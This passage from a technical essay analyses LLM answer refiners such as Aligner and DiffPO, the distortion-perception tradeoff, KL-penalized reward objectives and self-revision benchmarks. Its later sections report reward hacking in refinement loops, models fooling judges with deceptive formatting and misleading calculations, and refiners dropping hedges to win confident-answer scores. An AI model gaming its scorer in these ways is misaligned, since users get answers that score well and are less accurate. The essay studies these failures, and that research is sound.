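The right-hand side is the probability that the base model writes one particular draft y′ and the refiner turns it into y. But other drafts can lead to the same final answer. Ji and colleagues include them all in the corresponding equation for Aligner:

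π′(c | x) = Σₐ μ(c | a, x) · π(a | x)

Suppose the base model writes two drafts with equal probability, and the refiner turns one into a certain answer 80% of the time and the other into the same answer 60% of the time. The probability of that answer is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. Chen and colleagues' formula uses only one of these products, so it gives 0.4 or 0.3, depending on the draft. Ji and colleagues also use a single product, but they correctly treat it as a lower bound on the sum.

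The DiffPO paper then compares two answers refined from the same draft, so the draft's probability cancels. The remaining expression describes only how the refiner treats that draft. Measuring deviation from the base model requires the sum over drafts, because deviation is a property of the whole distribution of final answers.

In the training data, the preferred and rejected answers come from different models, and neither model was given the other's answer. The paper nonetheless states that the deviation "can be easily controlled" because the preferred answer "is derived from" the rejected one.

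DiffPO's training also has no setting that limits how far the refined answer can move from the draft. The objective at the start of the derivation includes a KL penalty, but the final loss doesn't. The KL divergence in L_Con compares the refiner's predictions with each other, not with the base model's. Raising ω strengthens the pull towards the winning answer, however different that answer is from the draft. In the image experiments, dropping the LPIPS penalty from a reward let restorations move far from the originals, and DiffPO has no equivalent penalty.

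### Scores that end up in the same place

The difference in training shows in the scores. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions, and a GPT-4 judge compares each answer with one that GPT-4 wrote earlier. The length-controlled win rate is the percentage of wins after an adjustment for the judge's liking for long answers. Chen and colleagues ran both refiners on the same six base models:

| Base model | Draft | After Aligner-7B | After DiffPO-9B |
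|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-SFT | 20.15 | 18.27 | 48.99 |
| Llama-3-8B-SFT | 22.09 | 20.41 | 49.72 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 32.81 | 28.88 | 56.22 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 36.83 | 32.53 | 55.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 45.03 | 42.15 | 57.89 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 51.60 | 45.14 | 55.13 |

Aligner lowered every score a little but left the models in the same order. On average, a 10-point lead between models' drafts shrank to about 9 points after Aligner and to 2.4 points after DiffPO-9B. This pattern would be expected if Aligner mostly copies the draft and DiffPO mostly writes its own answers. The copying did not help Aligner's scores, and on MT-Bench, a test with follow-up questions, its revisions scored between 1.3 and 2 points out of 10 lower than the drafts.

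A wider test of DiffPO-9B used drafts from twelve base models, ranging from a one-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o. The drafts scored between 15.57 and 54.93, and DiffPO-9B's revisions scored between 50.70 and 59.66.

Refined answers also score within a narrow range that depends on the version of DiffPO. DiffPO-2B, built on Gemma-2-2B, brought five base models to between 39.42 and 43.89. The weakest gained nearly 24 points, but Qwen2.5-14B fell from 51.60 to 43.70. DiffPO-8B, built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, brought four base models to between 34.42 and 36.44, close to the 36.83 that Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores without any refiner. So the judge rated the revised answers about as highly as the answers the refiner's underlying model (its backbone) would have written by itself.

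DiffPO-9B is built on Gemma-2-9B-it. Chen and colleagues don't report Gemma's score on its own, but *SimPO* (2024) lists it at 51.1, well above the much larger Claude 3 Opus at 40.5. That score comes from the standard version of the test, whereas Chen and colleagues cut all answers to 256 tokens, which seems to raise scores. A Llama-3-8B model trained with the SimPO method scores 44.7 in the standard version and 52.57 in theirs. If Gemma gained as much, it would score about 59 on its own, close to the best result with DiffPO-9B.

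Chen and colleagues describe their results as a weak model improving strong ones, with Llama-3-70B rising from 46.14 to 58.18 and GPT-4o from 53.64 to 58.91. But Gemma-2-9B isn't a weak model by this benchmark, and replacing a stronger model's answers with Gemma's could produce much the same gain.

The training details fit this reading. Gemma-2-9B was one of the six models that supplied answers, and probably the best of them by a preference score, so the refiner may often have been trained to reproduce its own backbone's answer. The published learning rate is also only 10⁻⁹, so unless that figure is a misprint, training barely changed the backbone. The optimizer, Adam, moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate at every step, so even 100,000 steps would shift a parameter by only about 0.0001, around a hundredth of the typical parameter size in such models.

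None of this proves that DiffPO discards the draft. A refiner that only repaired faults would also help weak drafts more than strong ones, because weak drafts have more faults, and the scores would converge. Fault repair is a harder way to explain why DiffPO-2B made Qwen2.5-14B's answers so much worse, but a refiner can make good writing worse while keeping its claims.

Preference scores also measure how much a revision is liked rather than what it says, so two revisions can score the same and have no claims in common. A refiner might also give every draft the same agreeable style and leave the facts alone, which would make the scores more similar without replacing the answers.

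The drafts had some influence on the revisions. Across the twelve base models, drafts that scored 10 points higher had revisions that scored about 1.6 points higher. The final scores spanned about 9 points, which is too wide a range to be chance with 805 questions. They would have been nearly identical if every output had been Gemma's own answer to the prompt. But the scores can't show whether the drafts' claims are what carried over.

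Comparing each revision with its draft would show how much the refiner relies on the draft, and so would running the refiner with no draft or with the wrong one. Chen and colleagues report neither test, and their benchmarks and appendix don't measure what a revision kept, added or dropped. They also used ArmoRM both to choose the training targets and to score one of their three benchmarks.

### Is it the pairs or the loss?

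Aligner and DiffPO differ in both their training pairs and their loss, so the comparison above can't separate the effects of the two. An experiment by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models*, comes closer. As a baseline for their own method, they trained small Aligners on a set of human preferences, with the answers people had rejected as drafts and the answers they had chosen as targets. The loss was therefore Aligner's, but the targets were separate answers, as in DiffPO.

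The results also resembled DiffPO's. With both Llama and Qwen, a small refiner lowered the large model's helpfulness score, as rated by GPT-4, to roughly what a model of the refiner's size scored alone. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 68.03 alone and 55.31 after a 1-billion-parameter Aligner revised its answers, while a 1-billion-parameter model alone scored 56.09. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 74.53 to 60.06, and a 3-billion-parameter model alone scored 62.79.

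Ji and colleagues got the opposite result with real corrections. Their 2-billion-parameter Aligner raised GPT-4 Turbo's AlpacaEval 2 score from 55.0 to 58.3. It must have kept a good part of GPT-4 Turbo's text, because a model that small could hardly have reached this score by writing the answers itself. DiffPO-2B, which has a newer backbone of similar size, never scored above 44.

This suggests that the pairs are the main thing keeping a refiner close to the draft, though the two experiments also used different backbones, data and tests. Liu and colleagues offer another explanation, that the drafts their Aligners were given in use didn't resemble the rejected answers from training. Liu and colleagues also had an interest in Aligner, a rival method, performing badly.

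Their own method avoids the problem by never revising a finished draft. The base model proposes several candidates for the next token, and a small second model picks one. If the two models' predictions differ too much (a KL divergence above 0.1), the method uses the base model's choice instead. Every token therefore has a reasonable probability under the base model, which keeps the output close to what that model might have written. However, there is no draft whose claims the method could preserve.

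### Correcting one sentence at a time, or just asking

*Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) applies Aligner's loss to single sentences. The base model writes a sentence, the refiner corrects it, and the base model continues from the corrected version. Large models wrote the training targets by rewriting sentences under the rule "Rewrite the bad, improve the neutral, and keep the good", so the targets are again edits.

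An edit to one sentence is easy to check, but the base model then builds on that sentence, so a change can spread to the rest of the text. If the refiner turned the newsletter's opening into "Our new compost raised the tomato harvest by 10%", the base model might never mention the sun, and there would be no complete draft to show that it otherwise would have. In mathematics this is an advantage, because correcting an early step can prevent later mistakes. With Stream Aligner-8B, the share of problems that Llama3-70B-Instruct solved rose by 3.5 percentage points.

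Additional rounds of correction can reduce helpfulness. When a 2-billion-parameter Stream Aligner corrected Llama2-70B-Chat, the net win rate for helpfulness rose from 63.2% after one round to 76.1% after three, then fell to 9.9% by the tenth. Lou and colleagues attribute the fall to answers becoming too wordy. Harmlessness fluctuated but was generally higher in the later rounds.

Prompted self-revision, as in Self-Refine, needs no training. In Constitutional AI, a model revises its answers according to a written list of principles. The developers trained on these revisions, but the prompts also work without training. Ji and colleagues compared Aligner-7B with these prompts and with a self-critique method on four base models. Aligner had the best net win rate in six of eight comparisons. With GPT-4, self-critique did better on helpfulness (+26.6%, against +17.5% for Aligner and +20.0% for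 the constitutional prompts), while Aligner did better on harmlessness.

Prompted revision has no training pairs to encourage copying, so fidelity depends on the prompt and how well the model follows it. Trained refiners can also take instructions. When Ji and colleagues told Aligner to prioritize empathy, helpfulness or harmlessness, its revisions improved on those qualities. Aligner could also be told to keep every claim and every expression of doubt in the draft, but they didn't try that.

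## Which restoration results carry over to refined text

Aligner and DiffPO seem to keep very different amounts of the draft, which suggests that losing content depends mostly on training. But some loss could also be unavoidable. In image restoration, accuracy and realism conflict for every possible method once the damage has destroyed information. Whether refined text faces the same limit depends on what takes the place of the original image:

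| Stand-in for the original | What the refiner receives | Distortion | Does the theorem apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ideal answer, of which the draft is a damaged version | Prompt and draft | Distance from the ideal answer | Yes, if the refiner has no other source of information |
| The draft itself | The complete draft | Distance from the draft | No, because the refiner can copy it |
| The answer the user has in mind | The prompt | Distance from what the user wanted | Yes, unless the refiner can ask |

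### The theorem in translation

Nobody seems to have applied the theorem to refined answers, but Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, extended it to machine translation. They measure accuracy by comparing a translation with its source, with a professional translation, or with both. Naturalness is their counterpart of perceptual quality, and it compares a system's translations, taken together, with text that people originally wrote in the target language. If Q is the distribution of the system's outputs, R is the distribution of native text and D is a divergence, their curve is

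A(N) = the maximum of −E[Δ] over all systems with −D(Q, R) ≥ N

This is Blau and Michaeli's curve turned upside down, so it never rises, and it is concave if the divergence is convex.

The reason for the conflict is different. Blau and Michaeli's proof requires damage that loses information, while Flamich and colleagues only require that R doesn't depend on the translation task. The output distribution of the most accurate system would then equal R only by coincidence. In their example, the translator receives the full German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett". "My teacher is nice" is natural English but omits that the teacher is a woman, while "My female teacher is nice" includes it but sounds odd. This kind of conflict can be very small, and Flamich and colleagues expect it to be mild between close languages such as Spanish and Catalan.

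To estimate the curve, they had Gemini 1.5 Flash write 1,024 German translations of each English test sentence. For each sentence, they picked the candidate with the best weighted sum of accuracy and naturalness, then repeated this with many weights. The resulting curve fell and was concave, which they say verifies the theory. But picking by a weighted sum produces that shape from any set of candidates and any two scores that rank different candidates first. The experiment can therefore measure how strongly accuracy and naturalness conflict, but it can't confirm the theorem.

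Real translation systems provide better evidence. Flamich and colleagues plotted human ratings of the systems that entered WMT24, an annual translation contest. Among the weaker systems, accuracy and fluency rose together. Among the best, more accurate systems tended to be less fluent, most clearly in translations from English to German and from Japanese to Chinese. Super-resolution algorithms showed the same pattern.

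In *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation*, Griebel and Underwood (2026) studied 130,486 translated paragraphs from 106 novels. Paragraphs that read more like original writing tended to score lower for faithfulness to the source, whether translated by humans or by Google Translate. For TranslateGemma, a language model, the correlation was weaker and often not statistically significant.

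### The draft as a damaged answer

Aligner's training data fits the first row of the table. The correction corresponds to the original image, and the question and draft correspond to the damaged one. The proof only needs pairs with a joint distribution, so it doesn't matter that people write the correction after the draft, while a photograph exists before its blurred copy. Distortion is the distance between the model's revision and the correction. The data also meets Blau and Michaeli's condition that information is missing, since two people would correct the same draft differently.

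The theorem therefore applies, and the revisions closest to the corrections on average will not, except by coincidence, resemble the corrections as a group. Suppose four in five correctors would cut a joke from a certain kind of answer and the fifth would keep it. A refiner designed to match the correction as often as possible would always cut the joke, so none of its revisions would contain one, although a fifth of the corrections would.

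The results about squared error don't carry over as easily, because they depend on averaging, and the average of two sentences isn't a sentence. Text therefore has no posterior mean, and a program can't average the outputs of an accurate refiner and a realistic one, as Freirich and colleagues do with pixels. But it can still choose at random between the two refiners, and the proof of convexity requires only that.

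A refiner that searches the web or has more factual knowledge than the base model can use information beyond its input. The theorem still holds if this extra information counts as part of the input, but the limits change. In the one-number example, the most accurate restorer had an error of 0.5 with one reading. With a second, equally noisy reading of the same value, a perfectly realistic restorer can have an error of only 0.367, so it is both more accurate and more realistic than the first. Similarly, a refiner that looks up facts can both make an answer more accurate and raise its score.

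In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show how much the refiner's ability matters. They had DeepSeek-V3 revise literary translations by a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-14B, and a judge model scored the results out of 100. The score rose from 64.8 to 83.1 after one revision and reached 88.3 in later rounds. When the weak model revised DeepSeek-V3's translations instead, the score fell from 85.7 to 75.9. No theorem made this loss unavoidable, since the weak model had the source text and could have returned DeepSeek-V3's translation unchanged.

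They also had DeepSeek-V3 revise its own translations with and without the source. With the source, fluency rose by 2.6 points and accuracy barely changed (−0.2). Without it, fluency rose by 2.0 points and accuracy fell by 3.8, despite an instruction in the prompt not to change the meaning. This loss was avoidable too, since the draft already contained the meaning the model had to keep.

### Claims as labels

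Readers often care about one claim more than about the whole text. Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2019), in *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff*, extended the theorem in a way that suits this. They suppose that every original belongs to one of two classes, and they ask how often a classifier gets the class wrong when it has only the restored version. For text, the class could be the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the compost raised the harvest, and the reader would be the classifier. For a fixed classifier c₀, they define

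C(D, P) = the minimum error rate of c₀ on X̂, over all restorers with E[Δ(X, X̂)] ≤ D and d(p_X, p_X̂) ≤ P

They prove that this function never increases when either limit is relaxed, and that it is convex if the divergence is. They conclude that distortion, unrealism and classification error can't all be minimal at once, but this already follows from the conflict between distortion and unrealism. Their proof doesn't show that classification has to get worse when realism improves, because a function that never increases can stay constant.

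If the class in the one-number example is whether X is above or below zero, the classification error is the same along the whole optimal curve. Every restorer from Y/2 to Y/√2 multiplies Y by a positive number, so its output has the same sign as Y. These restorers all get the class wrong 25% of the time, the lowest possible rate. Posterior sampling, which adds random noise, gets it wrong 33% of the time. So a restorer can become more realistic without losing any information about the class, and a refiner could likewise change the style of every answer while leaving a claim as easy to recognize as before.

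Another of their theorems, however, shows that the best possible classifier makes at least as many errors on processed data as on the original data. So if a refiner works only from the draft, even an ideal reader can't learn more about the truth from the revision than from the draft. Ordinary readers still can, because they may misunderstand a clumsy sentence in the draft that an ideal reader would understand.

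### The draft as the reference

If someone asks for a comma check, the draft is the standard, and distortion is the distance between the draft and the revision. The refiner receives the original undamaged, so no information is missing and the theorem doesn't apply. Returning every draft unchanged would give zero distortion and exactly the same distribution as the drafts, so minimizing distortion doesn't conflict with matching the distribution.

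A conflict does appear if the revisions have to resemble a different population, as translations have to resemble native text. Suppose 90% of drafts mention the extra sun, but only 50% of the answers that people like best do. To match that rate, a refiner has to remove the sun from at least 40% of all drafts, even though it has all the information it needs to keep it.

Tan and colleagues found signs that revisions move towards a different population. They calculated the average log-probability per token that DeepSeek-V3 assigned to its translations, with and without the source text as context. After four rounds of revising single sentences, the average had risen by 0.057 without the source and fallen by 0.175 with it. By these probabilities, the revisions had become more typical as prose and less likely as translations of the source. They describe this as a projection towards the kind of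 text the refiner prefers, with the draft as an anchor.

Language models also seem to change more of a draft than human editors do. In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026), human editors changed 52.2% of the segments in drafts by human translators, while language models changed 87 to 99%. These percentages don't measure how much the meaning changed.

### The prompt as an incomplete record

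The secretary didn't say whether she wanted gardening tips. If we treat the answer she had in mind as the original, her prompt is the damaged version, and distortion is the distance between the refined answer and the one she wanted. The draft adds no information about what she wanted, because the base model wrote it from the same prompt.

This case matches the theorem best. People with different wishes send the same prompt, and general knowledge isn't enough to tell which of them wrote it. Suppose 60% of the people who send a request want 40 words and the other 40% want 400. The length with the lowest average squared error is 184 words, which none of them want, just as the grey row matches none of the possible originals.

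Unlike a restorer, a refiner can ask the user what they want. It can also put a short answer first and the details below. And it isn't clear why anyone would want perfect realism here. If 40% of the people who send a request want 400 words, matching that distribution would mean giving 400 words to a random 40% of them, whatever each one wanted.

### Tilting the base model towards a score

In all the versions above, realism measures how close the outputs are to some population of texts. A preference score instead gives each answer its own number, and the highest number may go to an answer that hardly anyone would write. To limit this, developers usually subtract a KL penalty. The standard objective, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) states it, is to choose the distribution of answers π that maximizes

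E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x))

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, r is the preference score, π_ref is the base model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be divided by a constant to make the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the base model gives a plain answer with probability 0.9 and an embellished one with probability 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0 and 1. At β = 1, the plain answer keeps its weight of 0.9, and the embellished one gets 0.1 × e, or 0.272. The embellished answer's share is therefore 0.272/1.172, or 0.23. At β = 0.25, the embellished answer's weight is 0.1 × e⁴, or 5.46, and its share is 0.86.

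*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that maximizing this objective is equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence between the trained model and π*. Training therefore matches the base model's population reweighted towards higher scores, which need not resemble anything people write. Suppose the base model also invents glowing testimonials in one answer out of a thousand, taken from the plain answer's share, and the reward model scores those answers 3. They make up 1.7% of the output at β = 1 and 96% at β = 0.25.

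Repeating a mild optimization has the same effect as weakening the penalty. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that k rounds, each with a penalty for moving away from the previous round's result, have the same solution as one round with β/k. For the plain and embellished answers at β = 1, this gives:

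| Rounds | Embellished share | KL from previous round | KL from base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.08 | 1.58 |

Each round stays close to the one before, but after four rounds most answers are embellished. A refinement loop that compares each revision only with the previous version could drift in the same way. But the formula describes only the result of perfect training. In Ackermann and colleagues' summarization experiments, repeated rounds and a single run with a weaker penalty reached similar scores on the reward model, as predicted, but the repeated rounds scored clearly higher on a separate reward model that stood in for true preferences.

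Developers can also change β after training. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, proved that the solutions for different values of β are all blends of the base model and a single trained model. For each new token, their program multiplies the trained model's logits (the raw scores for every possible next token) by λ and the base model's by 1 − λ, then adds them. The result approximates a model trained with β/λ. If the trained model used β = 1, setting λ to 0.5 would lower the embellished share from 0.23 to about 0.15, and setting it to 4 would raise it to about 0.86.

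This is a convenient control, much like the lookahead in image restoration. But it doubles the time and memory needed to write an answer, and it requires access to both models' logits, which rules out many commercial models. Very high settings can also make the text incoherent, as in one of the paper's examples at λ = 10.

In the DiffPO paper, Chen and colleagues give a similar-looking formula for the refiner's goal, with the probability of the next version proportional to p(previous version, prompt) · exp(r(prompt, next version)). But the first factor is the same for every next version, so it cancels when the probabilities are made to add up to 1. Only the score remains, and nothing keeps the next version close to the base model or the draft. For the plain and embellished answers, the embellished share would be e/(1 + e), or 0.73, instead of 0.23. DiffPO's training doesn't use this formula,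 so the missing term is a flaw in the theory and may not affect the refiner.

### A divergence of zero and a different year

The KL-penalized objective contains no distortion term, because neither the score nor the penalty compares a revision with its draft. Even zero divergence therefore doesn't guarantee that a revision is faithful to its draft.

Suppose someone asks when a village hall opened, and the base model answers 1911 half the time and 1912 half the time. The correct year is 1912. Four refiners handle the drafts differently:

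| Refiner | KL from base model | Drafts whose year changes | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the draft | 0 | 0% | 50% |
| Ignores the draft and asks the base model again | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Always switches to the other year | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| Always answers 1912 | 0.69 | 50% | 0% |

The first three refiners have a divergence of zero because each year still appears in half of their answers. Only the refiner that corrects the mistake has a positive divergence, and it changes no more drafts than the one that asks again. A positive divergence means that some drafts must have changed, but the divergence never sets an upper limit on how many. To protect the draft, a penalty would have to compare each revision with its own draft, as LPIPS compares a restored picture with its original.

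### Text can hedge

Now suppose the refiner can't look up the year, and its evidence gives a 60% chance of 1912 and a 40% chance of 1911. It can write "1911 or 1912", which is ordinary English and asserts nothing false, whereas an image restorer in this position has to choose between a blur and a detail that may be false.

The table compares this hedge with two kinds of guess. It shows the average score from a grader who knows the answer and gives 1 point for the right year and 0 otherwise. The last column shows the score from a judge who doesn't know the answer and gives 1 point for any definite year and half a point for a hedge.

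| Answer | False statements | Grader who knows the year | Judge who likes definite answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1911 or 1912" | 0% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always the likelier year | 40% | 0.60 | 1 |
| A random draw, 60% and 40% | 48% | 0.52 | 1 |

The random draw is the text version of posterior sampling, and its error has a limit similar to the earlier one for sampling. If the most likely answer has probability p, choosing it is wrong with probability 1 − p. A random draw is wrong with probability at most 1 − p², which is never more than twice 1 − p.

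Some theorems show that language models must invent things, but they concern what a model can learn or remember. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training. It also points out that a model that always answered "I don't know" would make no such errors, though it would be a poor model of language. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) shows that under an idealized memory limit, the best strategy is to be confident about some false claims rather than to abstain. The same limits would apply to facts that a refiner adds from memory, but they don't prevent it from keeping a doubt already in the draft.

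For refined text, the refiner's incentives matter more than any theorem. Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students taking an exam that gives no credit for blank answers. A student who isn't sure of a date does better by writing "September 30" than "Sometime in autumn". In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), they again conclude that grading on accuracy alone rewards unwarranted guessing.

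A grader who knows the answer can remove this incentive by taking points off for errors. At 60% confidence, losing 1.5 points for a wrong year makes the guess worth zero points on average. A judge who doesn't know the year can't do this, and reward models often lack the answer too. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that they inherit a preference for confident, fluent answers from the people whose choices they were trained on. With the judge in the last column, a refiner that changes "1911 or 1912" to "1912" gains half a point even when the hall opened in 1911.

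## Whether higher scores after revision mean better answers

Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores higher without doing the task better. The score can't be used to measure how often this happens, because the loop selects for that same score. Detecting it requires a second score that isn't used in the loop, such as ratings from people who see only one version, or results on tests that are kept from the refiner.

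### A model that grades its own essays

Pan, He and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. They had one model act as both judge and author on 23 college application essays written by people. The judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 on grammar, depth, detail and style, gave an overall score and wrote suggestions, which the author then used to rewrite the essay. The loop ran for five rounds, with GPT-3.5 in one set of runs and GPT-4 in another.

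Twenty-three human annotators scored the essays with the same rubric. Three of them rated each version, and none saw two versions from the same loop. The researchers also had the model score each version separately, without the history of the exchange.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the humans gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the humans' and stayed high, while the humans' scores fell in the last round. The paper shows the size of this gap only in graphs. When GPT-3.5 read each essay on its own, its scores stayed close to the humans'. So the inflation came from taking part in the loop, not from GPT-3.5's general taste in essays.

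The gap depended on how many earlier rounds each role saw, which was either one or three. When both saw the same number, the judge's scores diverged from the humans', more with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. The gap was smaller with GPT-4, and the human scores for its later essays rose. With GPT-3.5, grammar was the only quality on which both the judge's and the humans' scores kept improving.

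One published exchange with GPT-3.5 shows that a score can be a poor measure of quality. The essay, about a student who learns to lead a school choral speaking team, originally ended with a joke about the team's result. When the judge asked for deeper reflection on leadership, the author added two general sentences about trust and motivation after the joke, and the score for depth rose from 7 to 9. In the next round, the author returned the essay unchanged, but the judge lowered its score for detail from 9 to 7.

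### Patents and a patent attorney

Newer models still leave a gap between judges and experts. Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Patenting*, had GPT-5.6 draft patents from technical reports. A separate judge model scored each draft from 1 to 10 on five qualities and wrote a report, which the drafting model used to revise. In a control, the drafting model received only a general request to improve the draft. The table gives the judge's average scores for nine inventions, with two levels of reasoning:

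| Reasoning level | First draft | After revision, general request | After revision, judge's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | 5.43 | 6.33 | 6.71 |
| Extra-High | 6.26 | 6.73 | 7.18 |

The judge's advice helped, but a general request alone produced 70% of the gain at the lower level and about half at the higher one.

A professional patent attorney then scored 22 drafts independently of the judge. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.83 for the figures and 0.62 for how fully the draft disclosed the invention. It was only 0.21 for readiness to file, 0.04 for resistance to a patent examiner's objections and 0.10 for the strength of the claims, which define what a patent protects. These last three correlations were not significantly different from zero.

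This doesn't prove that the revisions failed, since the paper reports no before-and-after scores from the attorney, and another attorney might have disagreed. The correlation for claims is also low partly because the scores varied little. The two scores differed by only 0.32 points on average, so both scorers probably gave most drafts nearly the same mark. Still, a higher claims score from this judge is little evidence that an attorney would think the claims had improved.

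In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026), subject experts judged how much more work original and revised answers needed. Answers revised in response to critiques more often needed no more work, but the differences between the versions were small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.55).

### What judges reward

Judge models have known biases that a refiner can exploit. Koike-Akino and colleagues point out that early work on MT-Bench found that judges favoured longer answers, answers in a particular position and answers they had written.

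Wording can also affect scores. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes an automatic loop that repeatedly revised the instructions of a working defect-finding system. After one revision adopted the judge's preferred wording, the share of explanations that the judge approved rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the share of reported defects that were real didn't change.

Other evidence comes from training, where a model has many more chances to find a judge's weaknesses than in a few rounds of revision. In *RLSR* (2025), models learned to fool small judges with deceptive formatting and misleading calculations, but GPT-4o was much harder to fool. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) argues that a judge without a reference answer measures how plausible an answer looks. Such a judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, but only 1.2% when it had to produce its own answer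 first.

That remedy works only for questions with one right answer. A judge that wrote its own newsletter item about the compost would have a second item to compare, but no proof of which was better. None of these experiments varied only how confident an answer sounded, so they can't show how much deleting "may" or "perhaps" raises its score.

### "Please generate a better response"

If revision works by finding and repairing faults, an instruction to improve should do nothing without a draft. Ma, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Alignment of LLM using Inference-Free Self-Refinement*, tested this. They had three models answer questions normally, then with "Please generate a better response" added to the question, and then with both a draft and the instruction. A public reward model scored the answers, and the win rates are against the normal answers:

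| Model | Normal answer | Instruction, no draft | Instruction and draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 3.71 | 3.76 (66.7% wins) | 3.83 (77.1% wins) |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 3.66 | 3.74 (70.6% wins) | 3.85 (87.0% wins) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.78 | 3.87 (73.2% wins) | 3.99 (95.2% wins) |

For all three models, the instruction without a draft produced about 42% of the full gain in reward. That part can't come from repairing a draft. More likely, the word "better" steers the model towards the kind of answer that people and reward models tend to prefer. In a test on Llama 3 without fine-tuning, adding the instruction made the answers people had preferred slightly easier to predict, and replacing "better" with "worse" removed the effect.

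The rest of the gain depends on having a draft, but it may not come from fixing the draft's problems either, because the model may instead write something longer or more detailed than the draft. The paper's opening example is a riddle about what runs around a yard without moving. The draft's answer is "A fence," and the revision gives the same answer with two more sentences of explanation.

Ma and colleagues then trained a Llama model with the instruction and pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The trained model scored almost the same with a draft as without one (3.04 and 3.00 on one dataset, 2.20 and 2.22 on another). This fits with DiffPO's scores, which converged regardless of draft quality. But a request for a better answer could also make a model take more care, and because the reward model and the win rates both measure preference, they can't show whether a higher score comes from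 care or style.

### A second look at the same question

Questions with known answers avoid this problem. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) had both models and people answer a question, then see it again with an earlier answer and decide whether to change that answer. In one test, they matched multiple-choice mathematics answers to the reasoning behind them. In another, they answered questions about the order of events, and in a third, they guessed a film reviewer's rating from 1 to 10 using only the text of the review.

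To put the results on one scale, Tao and colleagues calculated the information gained in a revision. If p is the share of repeated runs that give the correct answer y*, the gain in bits is

ΔI = log₂(p_after(y*) / p_before(y*))

A model that is right in 8 runs out of 10 before revision and 7 out of 10 after it has a gain of log₂(0.7/0.8), or −0.19 bits. For film ratings, the formula is half the logarithm of the squared error before revision divided by the squared error after it. As the researchers acknowledge, the measure only re-expresses accuracy and error, so it adds no evidence beyond the figures below:

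| Who revised | Mathematics, accuracy | Order of events, accuracy | Film ratings, squared error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large | 0.750 → 0.743 | 0.456 → 0.464 | 1.764 → 1.855 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.776 → 0.775 | 0.492 → 0.484 | 2.011 → 2.242 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.829 → 0.815 | 0.536 → 0.548 | 1.594 → 2.058 |
| GPT-4o | 0.801 → 0.787 | 0.528 → 0.528 | 1.760 → 2.021 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.948 → 0.953 | 0.536 → 0.520 | 1.786 → 1.937 |
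| Average person | 0.830 → 0.880 | 0.382 → 0.400 | 2.431 → 1.997 |

Revision barely changed the models' accuracy and made every model's film ratings worse, while people improved on all three tests. Claude's film ratings worsened by 0.18 bits, while the average person's improved by 0.14 bits.

The researchers also compared revising an answer with answering again without the earlier answer. In mathematics, the only significant difference was that Claude did worse when revising. On the order of events, Claude scored 0.548 when revising and 0.530 when answering again (p = 0.002), which contradicts the researchers' statement that revision never had a significant advantage.

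Part of the harm to film ratings came from the prompt, which asked models to agree or disagree with the earlier rating. When a different prompt told models to change a rating only if they found a specific error, they changed far fewer ratings, and the harm shrank but didn't disappear.

Models often distinguished wrong mathematics answers from right ones, changing the wrong ones roughly 3 to 21 times as often, but accuracy stayed flat. This could happen if, for example, 80 of 100 answers were right and a model changed 20% of the wrong ones and 2% of the right ones. If a third of its four changes to wrong answers succeeded, it would gain about 1.3 correct answers but lose 1.6.

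Tao and colleagues explain the failure with information theory. The model wrote its first answer from the question alone, so that answer contains no information about the correct answer beyond what was already in the question. This is true, but it doesn't mean a second look must fail, because a model or a person can notice something in the question that they missed at first. The people in the experiment also received no new information, and they improved.

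On the mathematics questions, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 revised up to five times but gained almost nothing per pass after the first revision. A newer model, GPT-5.2, fell from 84.2% to 83.1% after one revision. Much stronger models have since been released, and they may revise better.

### Twelve rounds of improvement

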